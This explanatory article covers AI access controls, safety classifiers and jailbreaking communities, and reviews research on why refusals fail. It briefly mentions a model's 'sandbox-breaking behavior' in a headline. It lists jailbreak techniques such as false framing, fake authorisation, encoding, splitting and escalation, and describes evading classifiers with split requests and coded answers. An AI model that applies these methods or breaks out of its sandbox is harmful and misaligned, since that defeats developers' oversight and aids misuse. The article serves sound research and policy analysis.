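# How hackers and independent researchers get round AI access controls and safeguards

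## The controls on AI models and the people who get round them

Companies that develop large AI models limit who can use them and what the models will do. A chatbot may refuse to help write malicious software. A developer may turn away customers in certain countries, or give its most capable model only to approved organisations. People get round all of these limits, some for amusement or research, others for money or on behalf of a government, and developers respond by adding new ones.

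An *access control* is any rule or mechanism that limits who can use a model or hold its weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them has the model. A *safeguard* is any measure that limits what a model will do for a user who has access. How well either works depends a good deal on where the weights are kept. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, and people reach it through an account or a programming interface, so every request passes through machines the provider controls. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

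### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Both use the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanied the launch.

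Anthropic split the release because the model is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April, it had already given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, which CyberScoop reported had roughly 50 partners at first and then added about 150 organisations in 15 countries. Releasing a model or its riskier features only to approved users is called a *restricted release*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, describes the same arrangement for the newer versions, with Fable open to all and Mythos open to organisations that apply.

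Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so only the software that Anthropic runs around them and its list of approved customers separate a Fable user from a Mythos user. In more than 95% of sessions, by Anthropic's early count, Fable 5's extra safeguards never trigger, and it performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. A person who gets past those safeguards therefore reaches abilities the model already had.

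### Who may use the model

The outermost controls limit who can use a model. Providers use them to keep out people they distrust or may not lawfully serve, and to attach a name to each account so that they can close it after abuse.

AI companies ordinarily control access through accounts, regional blocks and identity checks. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, blocked its services in China in 2024. By April 2025 it was preparing to ask organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some future models, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a physical photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, handles the check, according to The News International's *Claude now wants your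 passport*. Anthropic later added such checks to its privacy policy for consumer accounts, and Techzine guessed in *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) that the company wanted them for Fable and Mythos. An Anthropic employee denied any connection, according to NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data*.

These checks did not give Anthropic a reliable way to verify nationality in real time. When the US government barred foreign nationals from both models in June 2026, the company therefore suspended the models for everybody, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

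For riskier features the checks grow heavier as the safeguards grow lighter. Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page for applicants, sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply with a photo ID and an account of their security work, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
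- Red Team Access adds penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must attest to background checks and company-controlled devices.
- Specialized Access is for teams that test power grids, interbank transfers and similar systems. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

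*Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic put one model, Claude Opus 5.5, through ten multistage hacking exercises, five times each, under different access settings. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stepped in during 46 attempts and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked nothing and the model completed 34. Because the model was the same throughout, the difference between 0 and 34 completed attempts comes entirely from what Anthropic has approved the user to do. Anthropic ran the test itself, and the results do not show how well the settings hold up against someone trying to trick them.

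The provider does most of the enforcing in this layer, but it also relies on the identity company, the cloud firms that resell the model, the approved customers and, at the top tier, the government. Customers in the programme must replace their API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model) at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even Defense Access rules out long-lived keys. This is presumably because a thief who took a key from an approved organisation would also get that organisation's lighter safeguards.

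Access has also widened quickly. In April 2026 about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model; by December an independent bug hunter on an ordinary paid plan could apply to use one. Since August, Mythos has also powered Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, as announced in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). OpenAI runs a comparable scheme. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised offensive work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Giving another defender access helps that defender, but it also creates another account that somebody could steal or lend out.

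### What the model will do

Safeguards apply once a person has access to a model. They target harmful uses rather than harmful people, so a programmer can debug code on Fable all day and still be blocked when asking for ransomware.

The oldest safeguard is *refusal training*, which makes the model itself decline certain requests. Developers can't train a model on every wording of a request, and its answers vary, so a prompt that fails once may work when someone rewords or repeats it, as Kumari notes in *Explained*.

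A *safety classifier* is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. When a classifier triggers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. This substitution counts as a safeguard because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

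Deciding which requests to block is difficult. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits some outright, such as writing ransomware, and intends to allow others, such as fixing known bugs. Between them are "low-risk dual use", where the classifiers let many requests through, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Both security professionals and criminals do this high-risk work, and a classifier can't tell from the text of a prompt who is asking or whose permission they have. Fable 5 therefore blocks the whole high-risk group until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. The verification tiers are an attempt to supply that information from outside the conversation.

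Classifiers also make mistakes, so Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. These probably harmless requests are the *safety margin*, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Anthropic has been relaxing some of these restrictions. It moved the boundary of its biology classifier so that far fewer harmless requests trigger it, and according to its September system card, Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1 and called the safeguards equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop could come from a more accurate classifier or just a smaller safety margin, and the count alone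 doesn't show which.

The last safeguard is monitoring, the analysis of use after the fact. At the June launch, Anthropic said it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Some organisations have since obtained exemptions. Monitoring comes too late to prevent the first misuse, but the developer can use it to decide which accounts to close and what to repair.

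The provider enforces all of these measures on its own servers. Anthropic doesn't claim that any one of them is sufficient, and it thinks complete prevention is probably impossible. Its stated goal is to make the remaining workarounds take so much time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

### Who holds the weights

Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, with no account, classifier or log, and can retrain it to remove the refusals. All the other controls therefore depend on keeping the weights secret. Anthropic's own security staff protect the weights of Mythos 5, and stealing them would be a crime. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so although a licence may forbid certain uses, the developer can't shut down copies that people have downloaded.

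Distillation partly gets round this layer because the copyist needs only a large number of the model's answers, not its weights. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distill Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries, and it worries that the resulting models could lack safeguards.

Some security researchers cite open-weight models as an argument against the other controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, they complain that the limits on OpenAI's tier for defenders leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is fair for any task that an open-weight model can manage, but much weaker for tasks that need the best hosted models, because attackers have no substitute for those either. Its strength depends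 on the hosted model's *uplift*, meaning what a person can do with the model beyond what other available tools already allow.

### Jailbreaks, altered weights and unauthorized access

These evasions differ in what a person needs to carry them out and in what the developer can do afterwards, though news reports tend to call them all jailbreaks or hacks.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It doesn't change the model, and the user may have a valid account. Kumari points out that a successful jailbreak doesn't mean anyone has broken into a company or stolen its data. A *narrow jailbreak* unblocks one specific behaviour, while a *universal jailbreak* unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Jailbreaks also differ in which safeguard they bypass. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* distinguishes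 talking a model out of a refusal from defeating a separate classifier. In June 2026 an independent jailbreaker known as Pliny claimed to have bypassed Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone getting dangerous content past its strongest safeguards.

Altering the weights requires a copy of them. The change lasts, and no update to the developer's servers can undo it.

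Unauthorized access means using a model, or holding its weights, without permission, for instance through a stolen key or a false identity. It may not involve tricking the model, since a thief with a Red Team Access login could simply ask for an exploit. The developer can revoke a login or retrain a classifier against a known jailbreak, but it can't take back weights that have been copied outside its systems.

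### The people and what they want

Hobbyists have a consumer account, free time and one another's advice. They want to see whether they can get round the controls, or they want a chatbot that refuses less.

Independent and academic researchers want to find weaknesses and publish them. Many practise *coordinated disclosure*, which means they report a weakness privately and publish it after a fix or an agreed delay. Under the new access rules, an individual can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, so someone who works alone and specialises in attack has to join a firm or work without it.

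Paid testers do the same work by invitation. *Red-teaming* is attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and a *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting them. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty that involved more than 1,000 hours of testing and hired outside red-teaming organisations. Government testers can get more access. Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute early versions of its classifiers, and the two bodies found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release.

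Criminals want money, and Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to work hard to get round its safeguards. States can bring more staff, money and patience to the task. OpenAI has published reports on misuse by groups allegedly based in North Korea. Rival AI companies also have a motive to get round the controls. OpenAI investigated whether a group linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek had extracted large amounts of data from its models in late 2024.

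These people can all use the same technique because a jailbreak is only knowledge of how to phrase something. Once someone has found the right wording, which may take months of skilled work, others can copy it without that effort, whatever the finder intended. A classifier that processes only the text will give the same result for a student and an extortion gang if they send the same words.

Users still differ in what they can do with the result. Anthropic's draft method for grading jailbreaks separates skill with language models from skill at cyberattack, and people often have one without the other. A hobbyist may get a model to produce an exploit that he doesn't know how to use. An experienced intruder may lack the patience to find a jailbreak, but he doesn't need to if the hobbyist has posted his method online.

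## How jailbreaking communities work

A jailbreak usually begins with one person typing at a chatbot, and most never spread beyond that person. People share the few that work well on chat servers and forums, where others test and reword them, and some end up on websites that list jailbreaks for visitors to choose from. Academic researchers recorded this process in detail in 2023, when much of it happened in public. Evidence for later years comes mostly from journalists, security companies and the jailbreakers themselves.

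### Who tries, and why

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and people soon began posting screenshots of answers that the company had tried to prevent. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 people who were doing this in December 2022 and January 2023. They began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included Microsoft and Google employees, professors, students, an artist, a game designer and someone who did the inventory at a weed farm. The researchers also asked people to attack a model during the video call and explain what they were doing.

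The people Inie and colleagues interviewed jailbroke language models mainly out of curiosity and for fun, and partly because they worried about the harm the models could do. The researchers define the activity as non-malicious and highly dependent on teamwork. Their recruitment method probably influenced the "non-malicious" part of the definition, since a person planning a fraud is unlikely to discuss it openly online or agree to a recorded interview.

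Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 in June 2026, gave a more combative account to VentureBeat (2024). Pliny intensely disliked being told that something wasn't allowed, and saw each new jailbreak as a personal victory over the researchers and resources on the other side. Pliny also wanted to show people what the models could really do, and argued that jailbreaks unlock useful outputs such as songs and medical or financial analysis. Money was also a factor, since Pliny did contract work that included some red-teaming.

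Some people jailbreak AI for political reasons. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) describes social media users who try to jailbreak accounts they suspect of being bots, which the researchers regard as a non-violent way to resist political manipulation. Others want to produce propaganda. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024) describes far-right users who jailbreak AI tools. By then, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, counterterrorism researchers had been watching extremists brainstorm on social media about AI content that was offensive but legal, and so more likely to get past moderators.

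Finding a jailbreak is largely trial and error. Pliny told VentureBeat that the first step with a new model is to learn how it responds to different kinds of request, and credited creativity, pattern-spotting and practice more than formal training. Inie and colleagues sorted their interviewees' methods, all manual, into 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

Beginners can also jailbreak models. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people of varied backgrounds to try, and participants often succeeded whether or not they knew much about language models. Those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better, according to a summary of the study by Inie and colleagues. The study dates from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period, so it is weak evidence of how beginners would fare against the separate classifiers that Anthropic now runs around Fable.

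Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) got a compatible result from a much larger sample. They analysed more than two million real conversations, some from jailbreaking communities and others from general-purpose chatbots, and found that jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. Their measures, which include variety of vocabulary and how far a text can be compressed, apply to the wording of a prompt and don't capture how many failed attempts came before it.

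### How a jailbreak spreads

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, studied what happens after someone posts a jailbreak. They collected 15,140 prompts, shared between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources: Reddit forums, servers on the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly for ChatGPT.

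The researchers traced these jailbreaks to 803 accounts. Of these, 632 shared only one each, which together made up roughly 45% of the total. Another 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and supplied about 18%, an average of nine jailbreaks each. The most active account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved on to newer models such as GPT-4 when they came out. Shen and colleagues conclude that most people sharing jailbreaks are amateurs, whose prompts may not work.

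The researchers then sorted the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 groups. They call these groups "communities", but each is a family of related prompts, not a group of people. About nine in ten families contained fewer than nine prompts. These small families appeared on an average of two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. This is probably because people copy and vary the prompts that work and forget the rest, though the researchers offer this only as a possibility and didn't test it.

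Forum members do some of the sorting deliberately, by voting prompts up or down and arguing in the comments about whether they work. Yu and colleagues relied on those votes when they collected 448 jailbreaks, leaving out prompts with negative scores.

The earliest large family of jailbreaks has ChatGPT play a character who ignores the rules. It first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Families usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, so a developer who watched the forums could expect about three weeks' notice. That advantage shrank during the year. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three-quarters of new jailbreaks, and two of the later families appeared only on a single website.

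Some people tried to slow the spread. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, Shen and colleagues found members asking one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The Indian Express reported in spring 2026 that some people who discover a jailbreak keep it to themselves so that they can use it before AI companies try to close the loophole.

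Outsiders cannot count the jailbreaks that people keep private. Shen and colleagues found the Discord servers they studied through a public directory, so their data includes the slow-moving family only because it eventually leaked, and they would have missed any that never did. The 23-day average also leaves out jailbreaks that never leaked.

Jailbreaks also carry over from one model to another. The most effective ones people wrote for ChatGPT succeeded more than 90% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and on three open-weight models, although one of those three, Dolly, refused very little even without a jailbreak.

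Even a jailbreak that the developer knows about can still work in an altered form. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested dropped to a success rate below 10%. When the researchers then changed 10% of the words in the most effective ones, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Amateurs can easily do this kind of work, because they can reword a prompt and test it without knowing why it works.

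An AI model can also produce variations on jailbreak prompts. Yu and colleagues had one repeatedly rewrite 766 prompts that had failed, and 729 of them eventually drew out harmful content. If that result holds for current systems, jailbreakers need a crowd more for original ideas than for variations on them.

Some people turn jailbreaks into products, so that users never have to handle a jailbreak prompt themselves. By late 2023, users of prompt-sharing websites had begun to bundle a jailbreak with a model and offer both as a service, while they used the forums more for promotion. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (August 2026) reports on a chatbot for criminals that resells jailbroken access to xAI's model Grok by subscription.

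### The scene in 2025 and 2026

Jailbreakers have since spread to more platforms, which they use for different purposes. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at the threat-intelligence company Open Measures, says people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and develop them together on Discord. Sellers use the messaging app Telegram. Jailbreakers use X for promotion and often link from there to Discord, though Aliapoulios called this part more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data.

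Discord had much the same function in 2023, but Shen and colleagues didn't study Telegram. It is hard to tell how many of the jailbreaks sold on Telegram originated with hobbyists, partly because criminals also sell stolen data there. Aliapoulios finds the groups hard to separate because breaking an AI company's rules can be legal.

Some of the sellers may not have a working jailbreak. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2026) describes offers of jailbreaks for older Claude models on a Telegram channel, and a Russian-language post about Fable 5 on a dark-web forum the day after its launch. ZeroFox calls the jailbreaks "alleged", even though it sells this kind of monitoring and has an interest in finding threats.

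Pliny shares jailbreaks publicly. In May 2024, about four hours after OpenAI's GPT-4o debuted, Pliny posted a jailbreak that let users get the model to write explicit lyrics and attempt diagnoses from X-rays. By then, providers had sent Pliny warnings but had never closed an account. VentureBeat reports that Pliny founded the Discord server BASI in May 2023. This seems to conflict with Pliny's claim, in an interview in the same article, to have started jailbreaking only about nine months before the interview.

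The server began with a handful of friends from Twitter who set one another challenges. By around the end of 2025 it had 40,000 members, according to *Jailbreaking AGI*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Pliny and a fellow organiser, John V. Most members of such a group probably never post a jailbreak. One of the Reddit forums that Shen and colleagues studied existed only for sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks. It had about 13,500 members, but the researchers found 183 accounts, or 1.4%, that had posted a jailbreak in a form they could collect.

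Pliny and John V also lead a much smaller collective, BT6, which vets candidates for skill and integrity and has admitted 28 people over two rounds. The group wants to publish its data and has little interest in projects that don't allow it. Its leaders have turned down corporate work, and Pliny did not take part in a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic, partly because Anthropic would not make the data open. The podcast's hosts say hackers used gradual attacks, spread over many messages, years before academics described them. Hackers who didn't publish would have left little evidence for such a claim, which may be why BT6 cares so much about openness.

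Jailbreakers can also enter public contests on the Arena, a site run by Gray Swan AI, a startup that helps companies secure their models. The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan ran a competition there in which people attacked models in many different situations. More capable models tended to resist attacks better, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, but the speaker attributed this mainly to developers' effort and investment rather than to the models being smarter. The institute had still jailbroken every model it had tested. Such contests probably attract many of the same people as the Discord servers, but the organisers can record every attempt, including the failures, which people have little reason to post on a forum.

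### Why numbers matter

A large group may find a jailbreak that a small team misses. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each person has a 0.05% chance of finding a bypass in a given week. If *p* is that chance and *N* is the number of people, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

This comes to 9.5% for 200 invited testers and 92% for 5,000 volunteers. The testers would need 25 weeks to reach 92%. A developer that relies on testing before launch would have to delay the launch by that long, whereas volunteers can start on launch day and continue for as long as the model is available.

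The formula assumes that people's chances are independent. In practice, one person's failure lowers the estimate of everyone else's chances, because the safeguard may have no flaw that any of them could find. Suppose there is a 50% chance of that, and that otherwise each person has a 0.1% chance of success, which keeps the average at 0.05%. The testers' probability hardly changes, falling from 9.5% to 9.1%, but the volunteers' drops from 92% to 50%, and recruiting more of them won't raise it. Copying has a similar effect, since 5,000 people trying versions of one idea may all fail together.

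The number of members is also a poor estimate of *N*. If only 1.4% of the 5,000 volunteers try anything, as the Reddit figures might suggest, the probability is about 3%, lower than for the 200 testers. Developers can also choose testers for their skill, which raises each tester's *p*.

The formula leaves out the benefit of sharing. When one member posts a partly successful attempt and another improves it, everyone who reads the exchange has a better chance of succeeding. The 5,000 volunteers are therefore most likely to get past a safeguard when they share results but still pursue different ideas.

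### The argument over publishing

Pliny told VentureBeat that most AI companies realise that public jailbreaking is "a public service", because it exposes weaknesses before they get out of hand. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, a few prolific jailbreakers kept public collections of what they had found. Inie and colleagues report that model developers, who urgently needed help closing gaps at the time, used these collections too.

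On the podcast, Pliny and John V went further and dismissed guardrails as "security theater", measures that look protective but do nothing for safety. They think locking down a hosted model is futile when open-weight models are close behind, and that the restrictions mainly make the model less capable. They would rather people worked on securing the whole system around a model and on preventing harm in the physical world.

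The charge is too strong, because the UK institute found that developers who put more effort into safeguards get models that are harder to jailbreak. The subscription service built on Grok also weakens the point about open-weight models, because its customers pay for a jailbroken hosted model when they could download a model without guardrails for free. Some may just want convenience, but Yu and colleagues argued in 2024 that attackers had strong reasons to prefer hosted models, which performed better and didn't require several expensive graphics processors. Pliny and John V have a stronger case if they mean that no safeguard will keep everybody out. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, also thinks that determined individuals can get past guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort", as The Indian Express quotes him.

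The main argument against publishing a working jailbreak is that everyone gets it at once, including people who couldn't have found it themselves. A quick fix might justify that risk, but publication doesn't always lead to one. Shen and colleagues found five jailbreaks that worked at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

Pliny's own account weakens the "public service" defence. Pliny told VentureBeat that, as far as they knew, no provider had ever fully patched one of their jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words would get an old one working again. If this is right, publication gives developers little they can use and gives everybody else a working method. However, VentureBeat reports that OpenAI did patch the GPT-4o jailbreak. Publication led to a fix in that case, but a private report could have done so without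 giving out the method.

Jailbreakers can reply that publication informs the public as well as the developer, and that outsiders can't check a claim without the details. When Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim about Fable 5, for example, outsiders needed to know what the jailbreak had produced to judge who was right. Publishing the results alone may be enough for that, though a sceptic would want to repeat the test. The risk of publishing a jailbreak depends on what it unlocks. A prompt for explicit lyrics can circulate without much harm, but a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks would give anyone with a Fable account abilities that Anthropic reserves for organisations it has vetted.

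Private reporting avoids that danger, but jailbreakers often have nowhere to send a report, and most existing channels impose overly broad secrecy terms, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Developers may also leave a reported weakness unfixed. In spring 2026 the security company LayerX told Anthropic about a simple pretext that got Claude to attack a computer network, and it still worked weeks later, according to The Indian Express. Blocking the pretext could also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences.

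## Getting past the safeguards of hosted models, and what it costs

The pretext that LayerX reported was a familiar kind of trick. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation for why a model may refuse a plain request but grant the same request when it is disguised. Some developers have since added several more safeguards. In published tests, getting past them has taken from ten minutes to many hours of expert work, depending on the developer and the subject.

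### Why trained refusals fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in refusal training, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. A jailbreaker can write a prompt so that a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text. The model answers if its training to comply outweighs its training to refuse.

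The other weakness is mismatched generalisation, which means that refusal training covers a much narrower range of text than the training that gives a model its abilities. The model may therefore understand a request in an obscure encoding without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design new jailbreaks and tried them on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They began with 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming, of a kind the developers had already trained the models to refuse. The new jailbreaks succeeded on all 32, and on more than 96% of requests once the researchers added 317 that they hadn't looked at while designing the attacks. When they reversed the instructions in one jailbreak so that it encouraged refusals, it stopped working altogether. This is good evidence for their explanation of that jailbreak, but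 it doesn't show that the explanation holds for every other one. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for specific failures are insufficiently understood.

Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models wouldn't solve the problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from how developers train models, whatever their size, and a more capable model understands more kinds of disguised request. Later results fit this prediction. In the competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097), according to *State of Jailbreaks*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, without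 the classifiers that normally surround it. The model resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 had.

### The main kinds of jailbreak

Most jailbreaks use one or more of these approaches:

- False framing presents a harmful request as fiction, role-play or legitimate work.
- Restrictive instructions leave the model little room to refuse.
- Invented context supplies a fake authorisation, or a fake record of the model having complied before.
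- Disguise changes the form of the request, for example by encoding or translating it.
- Splitting divides the request into pieces that look harmless separately.
- Escalation starts with innocent questions and works towards the harmful one over many messages.
- Automated search uses a program that tries many variations and learns from the model's responses.

Jailbreakers often combine techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model may resist several techniques individually but fail when someone combines them, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

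### What each layer catches and what it costs honest users

Refusal training deals well with plain requests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about chemical weapons and explosives without using a jailbreak, and the models refused almost every question. Models do much worse when people try to trick them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, relying on its training alone, blocked only 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts.

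Safeguards also make models refuse harmless requests from honest users, although developers have reduced this. On OpenAI's test set of harmless biology prompts, GPT-5.4 refused about 30%, GPT-5.5 about 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. Across the same three models, the share of safe responses to the most dangerous biology prompts fell from 96.1% to 94.3%. OpenAI chose difficult prompts for its tests, so these percentages don't describe everyday use.

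Safety classifiers catch much of what gets past the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, explains how the company builds them. Staff list, in ordinary language, the kinds of content that are permitted and forbidden. A language model then generates thousands of examples of each kind, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another scores the answer as the model produces it, and can cut it off partway through.

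With both classifiers running, Claude blocked more than 95% of the jailbreak prompts, up from 14% without them. It also needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. That is about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations Anthropic checked, too few to rule out chance.

Attackers then found ways round this system because neither classifier saw the whole exchange. They could split up a request to get it past the classifier that checked prompts, or have the model answer in coded language to get past the one that checked answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement, which evaluates each answer together with the question. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one. The rate roughly halved, but two findings are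 too few to rule out chance.

The first replacement classifier needed about 50% more computing power than the old pair, so Anthropic added a lighter first check that uses numbers the model already computes while it writes. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to the heavier check. The final version used about a fortieth of the computing power of the first replacement and flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic.

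These figures are for classifiers that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Safeguards hinder honest users more when they also cover cybersecurity, as Fable 5's did. Their large safety margin later became central to the dispute over that model. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its earlier models. It acknowledges that they hinder some honest work, and lets people retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

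Some checks delay honest users only briefly. OpenAI added classifiers to Sol that monitor the model's internal activity and pause the answer if it seems to be becoming harmful. A second system then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

Account monitoring works after the fact, so users may get dangerous information before the provider bans them. According to The Next Web, hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model. OpenAI banned the accounts, but experts who examined some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. Monitoring also reduces honest users' privacy, and a toxicologist or a crime novelist is presumably more likely than most people to lose an account by mistake.

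Monitoring matters most for long tasks. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and that the attacker's costs grow exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of 50 steps. The chance of getting through all of them without a failure is

0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

An attacker who can retry a failed step, however, needs only about 56 tries on average (50 ÷ 0.9). The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of steps only if a failure forces the attacker to start again, for instance because the provider closes the account. A universal jailbreak makes every step likely to succeed, which is why OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks and why most of the tests below count only universal ones.

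### Anthropic's bounty and public test

Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers with a bug bounty. It invited 405 people, and 183 took an active part. They had two months to find a single jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

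No submission answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and none answered more than six with similar detail. One submission seemed to succeed at first, but only because a software error let participants receive a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. Attackers can exploit errors like this in the surrounding system as well as weaknesses in the classifier itself.

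The result was less impressive than it sounds because the early version refused far too many harmless questions to be practical. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, also objected to the all-or-nothing target because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic justifies the target by arguing that an amateur trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with nearly every step. That is reasonable for amateurs, but an expert who is stuck on one step may need only one answer.

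In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, but the contest lasted seven days, so none of them can have spent more than 168 hours on it. The total is therefore a better estimate of the time a community needs to find a jailbreak than of the time spent by the person who finds it.

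Anthropic points out that real attackers would have a harder time. Participants had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them.

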